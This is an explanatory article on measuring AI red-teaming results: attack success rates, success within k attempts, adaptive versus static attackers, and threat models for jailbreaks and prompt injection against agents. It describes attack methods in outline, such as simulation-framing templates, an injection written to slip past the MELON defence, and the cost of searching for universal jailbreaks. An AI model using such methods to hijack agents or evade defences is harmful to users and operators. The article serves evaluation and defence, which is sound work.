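# Reporting AI robustness when a few attacks succeed far more often than the rest

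## What an attack success rate counts, and why a few attacks dominate it

Red teaming means attacking an AI model on purpose to find out how it fails. Developers, government institutes and academic groups usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that got the model to do what the attacker wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026), its test report for Claude Opus 5, contains a typical example. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to plant malicious instructions where the model would read them while operating a computer through its graphical interface. Shade could optimise its attacks directly against the test cases. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded.

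Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, so a success rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes. All of them came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. If every attempt had carried the same 0.54% risk, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Fourteen scenarios are too few to pin down what share of all possible scenarios this attacker could break, but the overall percentage doesn't show that this model failed fairly often in one scenario and, as far as this attacker could find, in no others.

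### The parts of an attack test

Most published figures come from two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse, such as help with a phishing website. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides an instruction in an email, file or web page. An agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) reads the instruction while working for the user and obeys it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a 2026 blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking.

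The goal is the harmful result the attacker wants, such as a working phishing page or a deleted file. People who test agents usually call it a scenario. The attack prompt is the text, file or page that carries the attack, and an attacker can try many attack prompts on one goal. An attempt is one run of one attack prompt against the model. A judge then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that checks what the agent did, or a second language model that reads the answer.

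The simplest ASR divides successes by attempts, and "attempt-level rate" is a clearer name for it. Calculating it requires deciding what counts as an attempt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest behind CAISI's post, in which Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 models and 464 people took part. Participants saw how the model reacted before they chose whether to submit an attack for judging. The contest produced 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes. They divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

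The other common figure, ASR@k, is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Anthropic reported both figures for the computer-use test. Attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in one of the 14 scenarios, which gives an ASR@200 of 7% from the same data as the 0.54%.

Papers often call either figure the "attack success rate", and the confusion can decide which method looks better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case. An earlier study had reported success rates against the model Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters sampled 392 answers per goal, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they judged a single answer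 per goal.

### From one attempt to k

How much 392 tries can do for a figure follows from a short derivation. Take one goal, and suppose that every attempt on it succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

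1 − (1 − p)^k.

When k times p is small, the chance of at least one success in k tries is close to k times p. If p is 1%, ten tries give a 9.6% chance, a hundred give 63%, and 392 give 98%. So a goal that the model complies with once in a hundred answers will almost certainly count as a success under the rule used for Generation Exploitation, but as a failure under the rule used for the attack it was compared with.

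Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 "harmful" requests without jailbreaks, 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries and a somewhat different judge. Some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, are hardly harmful, which raises both figures. Still, repeating the plain requests was enough to achieve most of the success that had seemed to come from the jailbreak.

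A test has many goals, and attacks succeed more often on some than on others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each goal its own success probability p and treats attempts as independent once p is fixed. ASR@k is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the goals. This average can never exceed what the formula gives for the average p, because the curve flattens as p rises. Extra attempts add little on a goal where attacks almost always succeed, and nothing on a goal where they never do. For k = 2, if m is the mean of p over the goals and v is its variance, then ASR@2 = 2m − m² − v, so differences between goals lower the result by exactly v.

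The figure of nine scenarios for Opus 5 comes from the same formula. If each attempt had a 0.54% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts would break a given scenario with probability 66%, or about nine of the 14. Only one broke, so the probabilities cannot have been close to equal. The assumption that attempts are independent is less secure. An attacker that keeps reusing an attack that works will accumulate successes in one scenario, which may explain some of the clustering.

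### Where the differences come from

Some goals are easier for attackers to achieve than others. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, gives a small example from an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI tried to hijack the agent into five tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, with some tasks well above that and others well below. CAISI then ran each attack 25 times, and the average rose only to 80%, even though one success in 25 was enough to count. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been below one in a billion, and the average would have risen to nearly 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had almost no chance of working, however often CAISI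 repeated them.

Successes were also concentrated in the contest data for a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and participants broke it on 13 of 37 behaviours (the contest's word for goals). If the same number of successes had been spread at random across the behaviours, participants would have broken it on about 30. The comparison is rough, since participants chose what to attack and surely spent more effort on some behaviours than on others.

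Attack prompts differ at least as much as goals do. One contest participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks built on the idea that the agent was in a simulation, a "holodeck" with a fake control panel. Across nine models, that template worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours. Dziemian and colleagues also reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models. In that sample, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model, but none that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A few skilled people can therefore change the totals a great deal. The attack success curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 bent sharply upward at about the time participants discovered templates that transferred.

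*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the same effect for jailbreaks. It tests PAIR, a method in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another, with three instruction templates. Against the small model Mistral-7B, the best single template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Part of that gain comes from making more attempts rather than from using different templates, and these two figures alone don't show how large that part is.

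Repeating a prompt can also change the result. A language model normally draws its words at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer to the same request, though some of the extra successes on repetition may be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but it does not always do so on commercial services. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 had an exact-match rate of 98.5%, while Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 58.5%.

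Judges also add randomness. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop vanished when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the instability in that experiment came from the judge, not the models under attack.

Reruns of old successes need care for a different reason. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's successful attacks on the models those attacks had first broken, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some failures are unavoidable even if the model hasn't changed, because an attack that works half the time can enter a collection of successes after one lucky run and then fail on half its reruns.

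ASR@k depends on which of these differences the attempts sample. Suppose an attacker has ten prompts for one goal, one that always works and nine that never do. If the attacker picks one at random and tries it ten times, the chance of success is 10%, the same as for a single try. Picking at random again before each try raises it to 65%, and trying each prompt once raises it to 100%. A tester could honestly report any of these three figures as success within ten attempts.

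People often call results of this kind heavy-tailed, meaning loosely that a small share of goals or prompts supplies most of the successes. In statistics, a heavy-tailed quantity has rare values so large that they can dominate the total, as with insurance losses. Success probabilities cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense because they cannot exceed 1, but the number of attempts before the first success on a goal can be. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks only as a power of N, and some goals take vastly more attempts to break than others.

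### Two models with the same rate

Suppose a tester finds an attempt-level rate of 1% on two models, A and B. On A every goal has p = 1%. On B, 5% of the goals have p = 20% and nobody can break the rest. The share of goals lost depends on how many attempts the attacker gets for each:

| Attempts per goal | Goals lost on A | Goals lost on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

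B looks far better here. An attacker can never achieve more than 5% of the goals against B, but can keep achieving new ones against A by making more attempts.

But an attacker who would accept any harmful result, and who knows which of B's goals are weak, can try one of them ten times and succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. On A, where no goal is weaker than another, ten tries give a 10% chance. The difference comes entirely from knowing which goals are weak. An attacker who doesn't know, and tries ten randomly chosen goals once each, has a 10% chance on either model.

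Real models can move between these two shapes while the average stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, collecting 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The models thus shifted from something like B towards something like A, so the rate of success within 49 attempts rose.

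The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that an attack called ADV-LLM beat simple random alterations of the text against GPT-4.1-mini when each got one attempt per goal, but by 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead.

The attempt-level rate is 1% for both models, so it can't show whether A or B is more robust until the tester specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. An operator worried about a persistent attacker who wants many different harmful results should prefer B. A is the safer choice if a single breach of any kind would be a disaster and attackers share what works.

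## Deciding what kind of attacker the number describes

Whether model A or model B was safer depended on who was attacking. Any published success rate also depends on the attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers who disagree about whether a defence works often have different attackers in mind. A tester therefore has to describe the attacker before counting successful attacks.

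### When two rates estimate the same quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the study. Concluding that the new drug is better also requires assuming that the percentages are good estimates of survival among all the patients doctors might give the drug to, and that three-year survival is a fair test of "better". If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, readers would reject the comparison, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that papers on red teaming often make comparisons of this kind.

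An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. To specify that probability, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a "probabilistic threat model", which states what counts as success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions the attacker works under, including information and resources. The tester must also say how the outcomes of single attempts determine whether a goal counts as achieved, for example whether one success in 50 attempts is enough. Changing any of these changes the quantity that the rate estimates.

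Two attack success rates are safe to compare if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). Running more attempts narrows the error bars but does not make either condition true.

In one of their cases, a difference in counting could easily be mistaken for a difference in safety. The study that compared 17 jailbreaks also sent its 160 requests to eight models without any jailbreak and judged one answer to each. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest success rate, 31%, and Vicuna 7B the highest, 52%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% from Llama with 50 tries per request, so if that figure is compared with Vicuna's 52%, the safest model in the study appears to be the most dangerous. The Llama model was the same in both tests, but the counting rule may not explain the whole increase, since the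 temperature and the judge also differed.

The comparison between Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient has the same flaw, and the article suggests a fix. Greedy Coordinate Gradient refines a string of characters over 500 steps, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings from those steps and counted the attack as successful on a goal if any of them worked.

Measurement validity can fail even when the counting rules match. The study of 160 requests reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category "Political Activities", which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's rules and found that fulfilling one would clearly break them, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many of the ten ask only whether the model *can* help with some campaign task, and a "yes" is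 poor evidence of a breach.

Judges can also distort a comparison. In a worked example from the article, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

Few testers can meet this standard in full. Nobody has a random sample of what future attackers will want, so a benchmark's list of goals is always a guess. The argument also applies only to comparisons of rates. A single working jailbreak proves that the model has a weakness, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a lot of red teaming aims only to show that such weaknesses exist.

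### What the attacker wants, knows and pays

The most basic choice is what the attacker can see and change. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an attacker who can put text into an email, file or database cell that the agent will read, but cannot see the user's request or the model's weights. It distinguishes an attacker who knows only the agent's tools from one who also knows the defence and writes text to get past it. It also matters where the attacker can write. For the tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan planted instructions only where an arbitrary outsider could reasonably have put them.

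The tester also has to decide which goals count as a successful attack. CAISI's five hijacking tasks differed in severity as well as in how often they succeeded. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could enable many further attacks. It sent out the user's files much less often, but that would do far more harm than sending an innocuous email, which counted equally in the average. Some attackers also need to stay hidden. The benchmark from the Gray Swan contest counts a scenario as broken only if the attack meets all the listed criteria, which often include concealing the attack from the user. A test that requires only the harmful action will give a higher success rate for the same attacks.

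Someone who wants a model's help with a chemical weapon has many questions to ask, so one lucky answer is of limited use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore counts jailbreaks instead of answers. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or hacking.

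The number also depends on where the attack prompts came from. A tester can tune a prompt on the same goals that appear in the results or on separate ones, and can write a new prompt for each goal or use one for all. A metric's name is not enough to tell which the tester did. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one jailbreak study uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any of several prompts worked, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best prompt. The model the attacker practised on matters too. Gray Swan had trained the attacker in the Beam tests against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns readers to treat comparisons with other models cautiously.

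The attacker's skill can matter more than any of this. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 techniques and had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random jailbreaks (2%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) were. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

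The same report estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak for an attacker who draws jailbreaks at random, tries each on eight requests, drops any that fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. This would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate depends heavily on the quick first check. For chemistry on Grok 4.5, it is $102 with the check and $719 without it. For the two models that no jailbreak broke, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of about $14,200 per domain. That bound applies to an attacker who searches this set of jailbreaks at random, and other methods could be cheaper. All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and never revises a prompt in response to a model's answers.

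The number of attempts is only a rough measure of the resources an attack uses. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that sharing datasets and judges does not equalise the resources each attack may use, and proposes giving all attacks the same number of calls to the target model. Even then, one attack may use much more computation between calls. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, measured about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt for their own prompt-injection attacker and about 14 seconds for a rival whose attacking model writes some ten thousand tokens (word fragments) each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separate counts for calls to the target, to the model that writes the attacks and to the judge. It also recommends giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack, so that readers can see how much the attack improves on repetition alone.

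### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A static attack is one whose text the tester fixed before the test. An adaptive attacker revises the text against the model or defence under test. In January 2025, CAISI showed how much this difference can matter, using a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that is now several generations old. It tested the model in AgentDojo, an open-source test in which an agent handles simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, so the attackers had found a weakness in the model and had not just fitted their text to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked on the travel, chat and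 banking tasks.

Repetition had a smaller effect in the five-task experiment, where 25 tries raised the average from 57% to 80%. The two experiments used different tasks and started from different levels, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tester who only repeated the old attacks could not have discovered the new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the same point much more widely, on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some put a separate filter before or after the model, and some rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

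For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work. One method used the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third had a language model propose variants, score them and build on the best. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attackers' access ranged from full knowledge of the model's internals to only its answers. Against filters, the search also had access to the filter's confidence.

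Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method for preventing jailbreaks. The filter PIGuard did better than the others, with a 71% attack success rate.

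Attacks on the defence MELON show how an attacker can benefit from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the action as coming from planted text. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any of this information. When the attacking model was told how MELON worked, it wrote injections telling the agent to ignore them if its task was to summarise, and success rose to 95%.

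The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, where the search had up to 800 tries per scenario. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
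| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static figures come from a single template, and Nasr and colleagues tested on 80 selected AgentDojo cases. They warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, because they tested each defence in its original set-up, and those set-ups differed. Comparing the figures within each row is much safer. A reader who saw only the static column for GPT-5 Mini would conclude that it needed no defence.

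Resampling would not have corrected that impression. A tester who keeps rerunning a fixed set of prompts will eventually break every goal for which at least one prompt has some chance of working, and no others. The measured share of broken goals therefore levels off at the share those goals make up. Repeating the template on GPT-5 Mini might have produced a few successes, but it could not have produced the differently worded injections that the search found, typically within 58 tries when it succeeded against the undefended model. The problem is worse if the developer has trained the model on well-known attacks, because a public test set then holds the prompts least likely to work.

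Adaptive attackers also miss some attacks that would succeed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. It withstood an attacker restricted to one technique, forging conversation turns, in only 36%. The restricted attacker did better because the general one had not made full use of that technique. An adaptive result is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can achieve with the same access and budget.

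Adapting may help the attacker much less on the most robust recent models. Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo's fixed template broke 10% of 949 scenarios on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, and that up to 528 rewrites of it raised this to 67%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the template broke four of 97 scenarios, and the best of four adaptive attackers broke six. Haiku 5.5 may resist nearly all attacks, or these attackers may have been too weak to find the ones that work. The defence paper *RAISED* (2026) had an extreme form of this problem. Against most combinations of model and defence, its adaptive attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not treat this failure as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks.

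Adaptive attempts also need to be counted differently because each one builds on earlier failures. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer applies, and 200 attempts may amount to a single run of the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* likewise notes that several answers within one run are not repeated trials of the whole procedure. This affects how to read the contest that Nasr and colleagues held. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, every one was broken by at least one person, and the search broke 69%. But the search had one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, while people made up to several hundred independent starts. The best participant who tried all 29 broke 75%. A tester should report the number of separate runs as well as the number of attempts in each.

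### How many tries a real attacker gets

Many published tests allow hundreds of attempts, and critics can fairly question whether a real attacker would get that many. Damianakis and Psounis call their set-up "deliberately permissive". Their attacker knows what the user has asked for, sees what the agent did after each attempt, learns whether the attack worked, and can try up to 529 times. Real attackers rarely know the deployment so well, and they risk being caught each time they fail. An attacker who plants text on a web page may have even less control because, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes, they cannot decide whether or when an agent reads it.

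Attackers who query a model directly are also limited by money, usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring for suspicious or coordinated accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists these obstacles for people who copy a model by harvesting its answers, but they apply to jailbreakers too. Attackers can evade some of them. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection.

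A simple model shows how strongly detection can limit an attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability d. The attacker then succeeds at some point with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), an attacker who is never caught succeeds within 200 tries 87% of the time. If each failure also carries a 1% risk of being caught (d), the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 50%, and a 10% risk cuts it to 9%. An operator with good monitoring may therefore care much more about success within five or ten attempts than within 200. However, the accuracy of this calculation depends on d, which few operators will know.

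Nasr and colleagues defend large budgets because they want to learn whether a defence can be broken at all. They follow the convention in security research of assuming an attacker who knows the system and has ample computing power, and they don't think a defence should count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. The dispute is also less pressing for the defences they tested, because the search usually needed few tries when it succeeded. Among the scenarios it broke, the median was 110 tries or fewer for every pairing of model and defence, and often below 25.

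There is also a practical case for large budgets, because attackers don't have to practise on their victims. They can set up the same agent on their own account, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider can watch, and release only the finished attack. Their practice set-up may not match the victim's, but CAISI's attacks kept working in environments they weren't designed for. Detection therefore limits the few live attempts but doesn't affect much of the practice.

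A planted page can also reach many agents with no further effort. If it hijacks one in every 200 agents that read it, and 1,000 agents do, the attacker can expect about five successes. When all the agents run the same model, their outcomes are not independent, so the attacker may get many successes or none. This attacker makes a thousand attempts with one fixed prompt, whereas the adaptive attacker in a laboratory tries hundreds of different prompts on one case.

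Large attempt budgets therefore describe rehearsal and mass exposure fairly well, but describe a single targeted attack on a monitored system poorly. Damianakis and Psounis report the share of scenarios broken after each number of attempts, rather than choosing one budget for everybody. An operator who expects to catch an intruder by the tenth attempt can read the relevant figure from that curve, but could not recover it from a single result after 200 attempts.

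## Choosing the summary: averages, success within k attempts, and tail measures

After deciding what kind of attacker to imitate, a tester has to summarize thousands of successes and failures in a few numbers. In an invented example with one goal and 50 attack prompts, 47 prompts never work, two work 5% of the time and one works 90% of the time. The tester is assumed to know these probabilities exactly, so chance doesn't affect the figures that follow. Depending on the statistic, the tester could truthfully report 0%, 2%, 39%, 64%, 90% or 91%.

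### The average over attempts

If every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the attempt-level rate is the average of the 50 success probabilities, (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 50, or 2%. This is the chance that a single attempt with a randomly chosen prompt succeeds.

The average success rate is the right figure for estimating the number of incidents. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, even if some prompts succeed far more often than others and the attempts aren't independent. If the average is 2%, a thousand attempts with randomly chosen prompts will produce 20 successes on average. The average also needs the least data, since even one attempt per prompt gives an unbiased estimate.

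The weakness of the average success rate is that it depends on failed attacks that no attacker would care about. If one of 50 prompts works, the rate is 2%. Adding 50 useless prompts lowers it to 1%, although the attacker can still use the one that worked. Padding a test set with old jailbreaks that developers have already patched makes a model look safer in the same way.

The average also depends on how the attempts are divided among goals. Suppose attacks on one goal succeed in 5 of 10 attempts and attacks on another in none of 90. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives a pooled rate of 5%, while averaging the success rates for the two goals gives 25%. The pooled rate weights the second goal nine times as heavily as the first. In a public contest, where participants choose what to attack, the pooled rate reflects their choices as well as the model's weaknesses.

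### Success within k attempts

ASR@k is the natural measure for an attacker who can fail and try again. It resembles pass@k, which is used to test code-writing models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one try each and 70.2% within 100 tries.

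The obvious way to estimate ASR@10 is to run ten attempts on each goal and record whether any succeeded. This is unbiased but wasteful, because it reduces each goal to a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead ran n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c successes and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a tester runs 100 attempts on a goal and two succeed. If we pick ten of the 100 at random, the first success is outside the group with probability 90/100, and the second is then outside it with probability 89/99. Multiplying these gives 80.9%, so the estimate of success within ten attempts is 19.1%.

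This estimator is unbiased. Any particular group of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the fraction is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The binomial coefficients get very large (C(100, 10) is about 17 trillion), so it is better to compute the fraction by multiplying the terms (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, these terms are 89/99 and 90/100.

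Putting the observed rate of 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, as many people would, gives 18.3%, which is close to 19.1%. This shortcut is much less accurate with fewer attempts. If the true success probability is 2% and the tester runs only ten attempts per goal, it gives 12.3% on average instead of the true 18.3%. Chen and colleagues explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing k attempts with replacement from the n that the tester ran, so the same failure can count more than once. The underestimate shrinks as n grows, so a tester who runs more attempts per goal would tend to find a higher ASR@10 on the same model solely because of the formula.

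The estimator requires n to be at least k because it uses groups of k attempts drawn from the n observed. No unbiased estimator can avoid this limit, because the expected value of anything calculated from c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. When k exceeds n, an estimate requires an assumption about how p varies among goals.

The order of calculation also matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) advises calculating the statistic for each task before averaging, because applying the formula to a pooled rate generally gives a different quantity. In the Opus 5 test, for example, applying it to the pooled rate gave an ASR@200 of 66%, when the true figure was 7%.

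They also point out that if no attempt on a task succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, even though the true probability may be higher. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and reweights them to match the original model.

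None of this suits an adaptive attacker, whose last ten attempts are usually better than the first ten, because the estimator gives every group of k attempts equal weight regardless of order. The tester should instead report the share of separate runs that succeeded by the k-th attempt.

Another objection to measuring success within k attempts is that an attacker may not be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes an "oracle" that can pick out the right answer from k candidates. In their tests, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one try. When they generated 100 programs per problem and checked them all against the tests, it solved 77.5%. When they could submit only one of the 100, and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

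ASR@k can overstate the danger when the attacker doesn't know enough to check the answers. Someone who asks 100 times how to make a toxic chemical and gets one correct answer still has to recognise which one it is. An attacker who hijacks an agent usually doesn't have this problem, because if any attempt steals a file, the attacker has the file without needing to know which attempt worked.

A tester who has run n attempts per goal can calculate ASR@k for every k up to n without running more, so there is little reason to report only a single value of k. The full curve shows whether two results differ only when k is small. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training on about 500 business tasks. The training raised the average success rate in all five areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. When the models had five tries per task, the difference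 was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 tries it had almost disappeared. This is consistent with the training making the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, without adding many new ones. A new attack can likewise improve on an old one by succeeding more often on the same goals.

The right-hand end of the curve calls for caution because it describes very few goals. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made 10,000 altered versions of each harmful request and applied the same combinatorial formula to them. In any finite set of requests, the hardest one eventually determined the shape of the curve, and larger sets only delayed this. If attacks have succeeded on 97 of 100 goals, the rest of the curve describes only the remaining three.

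### The typical prompt and the worst ones

A tester can also estimate p for every prompt (or every goal), sort the results and summarise the list, for example by its median. In the 50-prompt example the median is zero because the typical prompt is useless. A few wrong verdicts by the judge barely change the median, so it is a good summary when the typical case matters. But it doesn't reflect the unusual prompts that attackers look for. It also cannot distinguish between two strong models, because it is zero for any model on which attacks ever achieve fewer than half the goals.

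An upper quantile focuses on the prompts that succeed most often. 95% of prompts have a success probability at or below the 95th percentile. In the example, the 95th percentile is 5%, while the 94th is zero and the 99th is 90%. Such jumps are common when the list of prompts is short, and they make the result depend on the software. A program that interpolates between neighbouring values, as many do by default, gives 48% for the 99th percentile, although no prompt has a success rate near 48%.

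With more prompts, several quantiles describe the list well. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports seven, from the 10th percentile to the 99th, for 700 harmful prompts, alongside the share of prompts that exceeded a threshold. These are quantiles of a classifier's harmfulness scores for the model's responses, not of success probabilities, which require repeated attempts to estimate.

The most extreme choice is the maximum, which is the success probability of the best prompt (90% in the example). Adding useless prompts doesn't lower it. An attacker who knows the best prompt has no reason to use any other, so a defender who expects attackers to share their discoveries should look at the maximum first. Taken over goals instead of prompts, the maximum describes an attacker who will accept any harmful result and knows where the model is weakest.

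However, the maximum depends on how many prompts the tester tried. Extra prompts can raise it but never lower it, so comparing the maximum from 50 prompts with the maximum from 5,000 is unfair. Luck also inflates it. Suppose 1,000 prompts each work 1% of the time and the tester tries each one 20 times. More likely than not, at least one prompt will succeed three or more times, for an apparent success rate of at least 15%. The tester should therefore rerun the prompt with the highest success rate and report its rate on the new attempts only.

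A low maximum success probability can also be misleading. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They estimated how likely each prompt was to make Claude models reveal a particular piece of harmful information. The "aggregate risk", the chance of at least one success when an attacker sends every prompt once, was sometimes high even though no single prompt was likely to work. If 10,000 prompts each have a success probability of 0.05%, the maximum is 0.05%, but an attacker who sends them all has a 99% chance of at least one success.

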